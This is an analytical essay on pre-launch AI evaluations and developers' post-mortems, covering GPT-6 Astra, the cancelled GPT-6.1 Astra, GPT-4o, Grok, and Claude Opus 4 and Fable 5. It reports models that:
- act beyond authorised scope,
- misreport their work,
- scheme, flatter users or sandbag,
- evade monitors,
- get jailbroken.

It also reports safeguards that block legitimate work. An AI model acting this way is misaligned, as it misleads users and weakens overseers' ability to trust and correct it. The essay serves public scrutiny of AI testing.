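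The main objection to this result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the test reveals much less about what it would do to real ones. UK AISI accepts this, but points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that would attack anything it considers fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

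OpenAI got its 0% in a different situation, where it had planted a vulnerable internal service next to the authorised target. Astra's better behaviour there is probably real, but it didn't fully carry over to the open internet. UK AISI also found no sabotage in a separate test where Astra assisted with safety research, so the difference isn't just due to UK AISI being a stricter tester.

### The early reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra

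Early testers look instead at whether a model is good to work with. Several complained about loops, abandoned tasks and confusing summaries in GPT-6.2. Keverenge also mentions a case in which days of attempted improvements to a coding project reportedly left it performing worse. Testers praised Astra for noticing problems that other models had missed, and for its unconventional solutions and impressive 3D projects.

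In its launch post, OpenAI emphasises that both models produce better results with fewer output tokens, the units of generated text that customers pay for. It also describes GPT-6.2 Sol as clear in its writing and intuitive to work with. Benchmarks could support the efficiency claim while the testers' complaints were also true, because a benchmark counts tokens and finished tasks but not the time a person spends working out what a confusing summary means.

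These reviews are anecdotal. The testers chose their own tasks, nobody knows how many had no trouble, and people are more likely to post about a spectacular failure than a test that went smoothly. Developers still shouldn't dismiss such impressions, as OpenAI learned when it launched the 2025 GPT-4o update despite doubts from some of its own experts. The complaint about early stopping is also more worrying because the card reports that both GPT-6.2 models more often omit known obstacles, and a model that gives up early does more damage if its output doesn't explain why.

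Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied on X that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch. He said he believed some reviewers had missed them, and acknowledged that OpenAI still had work to do on creative taste and ease of use.

How much a test of an earlier checkpoint reveals about the released model depends on what changed in between, and "substantial changes" could mean that OpenAI fixed the loops, improved something unrelated or introduced a new fault. The best way to find out would be to run the same tasks on the released model, several times each because its output varies. A tester who had kept the original prompts and files could do this in a day or two, and OpenAI could help by telling each reviewer which version they had used.

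If late changes are large enough to make a bad review obsolete, they might also make good safety test results obsolete. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. If a developer made its last changes three or four days before launch, an evaluator who then received the model would have about as long to test it as Apollo had. A developer that discounts early complaints because of late changes should therefore also repeat its most important safety tests on the version it releases.

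### Little time, suspicious models and conflicting results

Short engagements leave some questions unanswered. UK AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra could also follow constraints on its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning. But UK AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it didn't establish whether the model evades monitoring in practice.

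Difficult tests also tend to have few runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. The newer model is probably better at this task, but if the two were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

Evaluation awareness is harder to fix with more time. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo couldn't tell whether the model was less aware of being tested or just less likely to say so. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Evaluators therefore can't simply correct for awareness, because a model may adjust its behaviour to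 suit a different test from the one it is taking.

METR considers the overt faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misalignment. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide them. I think this makes it impossible for a developer to pass on behavioural tests alone, because both faults and their absence can count against a model. METR argues that evaluators need evidence about how a model came to behave well, which they can't get without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

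Evaluators also disagree. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card on thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements in the new Astra's biological capabilities, while SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. Two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. These judgements could all be correct if the evaluators tested different skills. Mowshowitz instead suspects sandbagging, and sees possible signs of it in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of UK AISI's work. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would need to compare results on the same tasks, with the same model version and settings.

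UK AISI and Irregular may disagree less about cybersecurity than it seems. UK AISI places GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, whereas Irregular's results show no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These findings can both be true because GPT-6 Astra was already strong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the earlier model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, though it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

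### Confidentiality and independence

Developers have some good reasons to restrict access. Evaluators may see trade secrets, and METR thinks it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks. Some findings would also help attackers. OpenAI shared its scenarios for novel biological threats with selected outsiders but doesn't publish them. Tests of models with reduced safeguards can also go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during evaluations by UK AISI and Irregular. UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but Irregular had intended to keep its tests isolated. The Hugging Face break-in also began in an evaluation.

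OpenAI also has a practical reason to invite the same testers repeatedly, since red-teamers who already know its policies and safeguards don't have to start from scratch with each model. But a developer is then choosing the people who will judge its product, and they may reasonably worry about whether they will be invited back. This can affect which subjects they examine, even if every published number is accurate.

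The approval requirement is a more definite limit because it gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential material. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, and it reports no attempt by OpenAI to block its conclusions. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supports such arrangements as a way to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

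A stronger contract could give the developer a fixed period to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no say over conclusions. The evaluator could then disclose that it had removed information, and roughly what kind. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in, and proposals to embed evaluators inside companies, address METR's request for deeper access. They don't by themselves settle who makes the final decision on publication.

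Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts, including those they haven't invited to test. They argue that companies' own access programmes are no substitute, partly because these aren't independent of corporate incentives. A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone access to a model before launch, so it can't replace the testing that METR or UK AISI does. But it would let outsiders check the released version, including whether late changes fixed the problems early testers reported.

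## What do developers do when testing finds a problem before launch?

When testing finds a problem, a developer can fix the model, delay the release, restrict access, release the model and disclose the fault, or cancel the release. It can also combine these options. For example, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, restricted its most dangerous capabilities, and then released it while acknowledging a regression.

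| Choice | What it costs the developer | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | More training and testing, and possibly new faults | How the final version scores, and sometimes what was wrong before |
| Delay | Sales, and ground lost to competitors | A reason, often before any full report |
| Restrict access | Customers who wanted the full model, and complaints about blocked work | What the model can do, though few people can check |
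| Release with the fault stated | Criticism, and blame if the fault later does harm | The most, because there is a system card and anyone can try the model |
| Cancel | Expected sales and some of the work | The decision, but little about the model |

### Repairing Claude Opus 4

Developers can easily keep a pre-launch fix quiet, because the public never uses the faulty version. Anthropic disclosed one in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which it launched in May 2025. It reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic linked this behavior to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which the company reduced with further training. It reported that the final model was far less deceptive in similar scenarios.

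Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't repeated Apollo's exact tests on later versions. Most of the public evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem this outside group found therefore came from Anthropic itself.

A fix can also be too narrow. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily address the underlying problem. He wants evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. Readers therefore benefit from knowing whether a developer created a test before or after it trained the model. OpenAI added this information to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after launch.

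### Delaying and restricting GPT-6 Astra

After announcing in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes what the company found in the meantime. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further tests led by experts, it worked out how to take over a computer when its well-protected browser opened a malicious file.

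OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the delay, because Sol is an older model. A score for Astra from early August would have been a more informative baseline.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Wider access for defenders would come later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The capability results in OpenAI's post are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, so most customers got a more limited version than the one those results describe. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People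 using ChatGPT or Codex could review a paused action and continue, but if a company had built Astra into its own software through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop.

OpenAI tightened access further for the next release. It planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals at launch only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on thezvi.

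Restricting access isn't always the developer's decision alone. GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview in the summer of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported that only users the White House had specifically approved could use it. He suspected that the White House misunderstood which risks were worrying. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. The second question is hard to answer because the approved users' work probably differs from everyone else's. But the preview let the public read about the model's faults before most people could use it.

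### Releasing a model with the fault stated

When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, it reported that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, sometimes by taking actions nobody had asked for. It added that the absolute rates were low.

Two months later, the same fault looked more serious. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, failed OpenAI's new test of whether models stay within their authorised scope about half the time (56% in *Path to Astra*, 48% in the launch post two days later). OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't contradict the July admission. Still, customers who had read in July that the rates were low could easily have underestimated what Sol would do when stuck on a hard problem.

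OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI still released the model, but added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which it said takes a significant amount of computing power. This monitoring checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so it can still work when the reasoning reveals nothing.

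The admission also makes one of OpenAI's reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably did behave better, but a model that is harder to monitor might also get fewer flags for the same behaviour.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the news, it confirmed that it wouldn't. The company cancelled the release because the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done and sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* cites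 a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor.

OpenAI's Saachi Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. That makes the failure easier to understand, since training a model to keep going can also teach it to get past obstacles it should respect.

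The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would still keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

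OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra than they would have with an October release. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time. If GPT-6.2 Astra uses the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, as seems likely, the cancellation was much like a delay for repairs.

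Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision, but not the way OpenAI had made it. Barez told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined "scope and authorisation". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the information released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

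That gap exists because developers don't publish system cards for cancelled models, so OpenAI published far less about a model it considered unfit for release than about the ones it considered safe. It is also unclear whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain distinguished between safety inside the company and the "extremely high bar" for models that reach users, so failing to meet that bar doesn't necessarily rule out internal use.

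### Could GPT-6.2 Astra have passed the same test?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the model's tendency to leave out known obstacles. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which missed a pass mark, but doesn't appear to have published that pass mark or any of the model's scores.

Suppose that a single rate measured how often each model misreports its work. On the available reports, both newer models have a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used a fixed limit, its two decisions are consistent only if

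*GPT-6.2 Astra's rate ≤ the limit < GPT-6.1 Astra's rate*

No one outside OpenAI can check either part of this. The decisions would also be consistent if OpenAI had raised the limit between September and November.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed on two counts, and its tendency to act without permission might have been enough on its own to stop its launch. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests of agentic work, which suggests that OpenAI made progress on that tendency. The two honesty problems may also differ in severity. Claiming to have done something that never happened is worse than failing to mention that a service was down, although both can mislead a user about whether the work is finished.

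Another possibility, suggested by Jain's trade-off, is that OpenAI made GPT-6.2 more respectful of limits and less persistent as a result. Early testers complained that the model ended some tasks too early, which sounds a lot like laziness. This is speculative, but scores for all three models on scope, persistence and honest reporting would largely settle the question.

OpenAI could publish GPT-6.1 Astra's scores quite easily. Its card for GPT-6 Astra already has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users, with tests involving coding and a broken search tool. If the GPT-6.2 card had included GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, readers could have seen whether the new model fixed the problems that stopped the old one from launching.

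### The employees who warned about testing

None of the five choices helps if nobody acts on a warning. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. They worried that OpenAI wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the releases on schedule. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

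Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, responded that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. He doesn't specifically address the exchange with the two employees in the article.

The reporters saw messages containing the warnings, which is good evidence that employees raised them. The claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous sources, and the newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article also doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

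OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that, based on later tests, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that's right, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own testing, which is close to what the employees had warned about.

OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The article doesn't name the executives who answered the two emails.

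### Should some test results always block a launch?

The employees' account is a good argument for developers to set launch-blocking thresholds in advance. An executive with a release date to meet can usually find a reason to tolerate a bad result. That's harder once the company has committed to a specific number, especially in public.

If a developer doesn't give a numerical threshold for launch, outsiders have to trust its judgement. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of conversation turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It concluded that the model still met its safety bar, but didn't state that bar as a number alongside the result. The conclusion may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether a rate of 0.1% would have stopped the release.

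The case for releasing a model and disclosing its faults is that millions of users try things no tester would think of. OpenAI starts with conservative safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Withholding a model can also reduce safety. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would give defenders a head start.

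How convincing this is depends on the fault. People notice and complain when a chatbot flatters them or an agent gets stuck in a loop. They are much less likely to notice a false report, because they usually rely on the report to find out what happened. Real use is therefore a poor way to discover the kind of dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. It is also an unacceptable way to discover faults that could do severe and irreversible harm.

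Before releasing a model, developers can learn something about how it will behave in real use by having it rewrite the last answer in past conversations. When OpenAI checked this method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to be useful for a threshold. But replacing one answer in a chat can't show what an agent would do over several hours of work.

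Fixed thresholds have problems too. Unlike a brake, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. A bad model can also pass by chance, especially if the developer can keep trying. If a model may fail at most 5 of 100 test tasks, one with a true failure rate of 8% would still pass about 18% of the time. If the developer tested five versions that were all equally bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of 50 failures, a model with the same failure rate would almost never pass. A threshold therefore needs a minimum number of tasks and a rule about retesting, so that a developer can't get a bad model through just by testing it again.

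Setting a threshold for one fault can also make another worse. A model that gives up immediately will never take an unauthorised action, so developers who set a limit on such actions also need to test whether the model still finishes its work.

The best policy probably depends on the kind of fault. Developers can reasonably release a model with visible, reversible faults if they state them clearly. For severe harm, unauthorised actions and dishonest reporting, they should publish a limit before testing and explain any exception they make. The limit could be wrong, and a developer might have to change it as its tests improve, but outsiders would see the change. They currently can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

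## How do developers explain a launch that went wrong?

Some faults get past every test, and users find them within days of the launch. The developer then has to explain itself quickly, often before it knows the cause. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 GPT-4o update is one of the better explanations because it covers both the technical cause and a warning that the company overruled, while most developers reveal much less about their decisions.

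### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

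Users reported that the updated model had praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects these and other examples.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that it had combined in one update to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

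A simple example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher total:

*total = w × main signal + (1 − w) × thumbs signal*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w*, the weight of the main signal, is above about 43%. Suppose this weight starts at 60% and two separate changes each reduce it by 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves it at 50%, and the honest answer still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, so a team that tested each change separately would have noticed nothing wrong. Together, the changes lower the weight to 40%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.68.

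OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI didn't publish the real weights. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The list of causes may be incomplete. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The post-mortem lists a change to the system prompt as a remedy, but doesn't list the system prompt as a cause.

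### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The model generally did well on automated tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback, so the good A/B result should have been less reassuring than it looked.

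None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. This was surprising, because employees had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Some expert testers who had used the model warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI describes these testers as internal experts who have experience designing models and know the Model Spec well. Some retellings omit that the testers were internal. Georgetown Law, for example, mentions only "expert testers", so a reader could easily think that OpenAI had ignored independent evaluators. The distinction also affects what should change, since more outside testing wouldn't fix a company's disregard for its own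 experts.

OpenAI had to choose between withholding the update because of its experts' subjective impressions and releasing it because of good results in automated and A/B tests. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, considers trusting the test results over the experts the biggest mistake.

The decision to launch the update was probably harder at the time than it looks now, because experts may well feel vaguely uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. If OpenAI's testers had doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one meant little, but if they rarely had any, OpenAI should have stopped the launch. The post-mortem doesn't include the share of updates that testers had doubts about, which would help readers judge how bad the mistake was.

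### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavioural faults, including unreliability and a bad personality, applies even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. This is its most demanding promise, because it would have reversed the April decision. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch process, and broaden its other tests and A/B experiments;
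- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch;
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI set no deadlines for these changes. Georgetown Law also points out that OpenAI didn't identify who had authorised the release or what result would have stopped it. By the end of July 2025, the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

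A blog post is a reasonable way for OpenAI to tell the public about the flattering answers, but it may not reach someone who stopped taking medication after the model encouraged them to. OpenAI could have displayed a notice in the affected conversations.

### The old instructions in Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI gave a precise technical explanation for a more shocking failure. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, sometimes without prompting. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored outdated instructions. They stayed in effect for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

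xAI experimented with the instructions, removing parts of them to find out which ones caused the behaviour. It blamed three. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Grok therefore tended to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, so outsiders could at least read the current instructions.

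xAI called Grok's behaviour an isolated incident and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The prompt may well have triggered the behaviour. But none of the three instructions was a request for antisemitism, and a model that praises Hitler when told to be blunt and engaging has a weakness that changing the prompt may not fix.

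The statement also doesn't say who wrote the old instructions, who approved the update or whether anyone tested it first. The problem was obvious within hours, so even a brief test on hostile threads might have caught it.

xAI took three days to get this far. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account acknowledged the posts and promised to remove them, while xAI didn't respond to questions from NPR, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes. The next day, Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users' prompts. That fits the echoing of extremist posts, but not the replies that nobody had provoked.

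### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's users also had to wait for an explanation, although the fault was much less visible. In August 2025, some complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs the company had introduced into the systems that run its models, rather than to a new model.

On 5 August, the first bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

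About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected was much higher than the share of requests because people send many requests. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong type. The requests weren't actually independent, because once one had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than the average user.

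The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks among the likely ones. Anthropic's method for quickly finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding this fault until Anthropic removed it in late August, thinking it had solved the original problem. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

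Anthropic is fairly frank about why it took so long to notice the problem. Complaints began in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations, a drawback of a policy most users would presumably want to keep. When complaints surged on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with the change it had made that day.

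Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use. It also says it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Some users had probably suspected that it did. The detailed account of the bugs makes the denial more credible, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

### Two messy rollouts at OpenAI

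OpenAI has explained its rollout problems faster but in less detail. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three things went wrong at once. One was that the system for automatically sending each ChatGPT question to a suitable version of the model failed for part of the first day. Sam Altman admitted the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", VentureBeat reported, but he did not explain why the system had failed.

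During the launch presentation, OpenAI also showed a bar chart in which a lower score had a taller bar. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", according to KnowTechie. He blamed human error by tired staff who had been working late, and pointed out that the charts in the blog post were correct.

The third problem was OpenAI's deliberate decision to retire several older models, including GPT-4o, on launch day (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o and found its successor colder. Within about a day, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman also doubled their usage limits for GPT-5 and promised to show more clearly which model was answering.

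Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had expected "some bumpiness" with the GPT-5 launch, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. A week after the launch, he conceded in an interview that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" and said it had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day, according to Futurism. His explanation was spread across a post on X, answers on Reddit and that interview, and he said little in any of them about why OpenAI thought it could remove the old models without notice.

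The rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a milder case. On launch day, 3 September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT subscribers would get the model "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. By 7 September, it was available on all paid plans, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI roughly kept to its schedule, but Altman still apologised because subscribers on the expensive Pro plan were used to getting new products first and he couldn't give them a date.

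When Altman promised access "soon", one user asked whether that meant next week, tomorrow or the weekend. Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered subscribers one usage reset as compensation for each day they had to wait. This is a sensible remedy for a short delay because the compensation increases with the length of the wait.

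### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits and suspension

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that one paragraph in the card revealed a hidden restriction. When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology were more open, since users saw a notice and a less powerful model answered instead.

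Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that the restriction avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. But the affected traffic would have been concentrated among AI researchers, who could have mistaken a weakened answer for the best the model could do and drawn wrong conclusions from it.

Some of those researchers protested within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the model might block more harmless requests while it refined the new safeguards. The company had disclosed the restriction on launch day, but in a document that most customers never open. Experts could find the problem from that disclosure, but it didn't let ordinary users know when an answer had been weakened.

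On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for everyone, for a different reason. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

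Anthropic complied with the government's directive but disputed the grounds for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass shouldn't be a reason to recall a model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The company later reported that every model it had tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

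Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a suspension of about 18 days. The dispute was mainly over how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify a suspension, and Anthropic had warned at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. The suspension is therefore weaker evidence of how the company explains its own mistakes than the hidden limits are.

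### Which accounts were the most complete?

The table applies the seven-part yardstick for a full account to these cases. The remedy column covers only fixes for the fault itself, not promises about future launches. "Partly" in the numbers column means the developer gave only a rough total for its whole service.

| Account | Events | Numbers | Cause | Known before | Who decided | Remedy | Outside check | Weakest point |
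|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | OpenAI explained why it overruled its testers, but not who did so. |
| Grok's posts | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | xAI didn't explain how the update got past its checks, if there were any. |
| GPT-5 launch | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Altman admitted mistakes but explained little about removing the older models. |
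| Claude's three bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic never lowers quality to cope with demand. |
| GPT-6 Astra rollout | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | "Soon" gave subscribers no date to plan around. |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Anthropic regretted a tradeoff without explaining how it had made it. |
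| Fable 5's suspension | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | The evidence that the bypass was minor comes mostly from Anthropic. |

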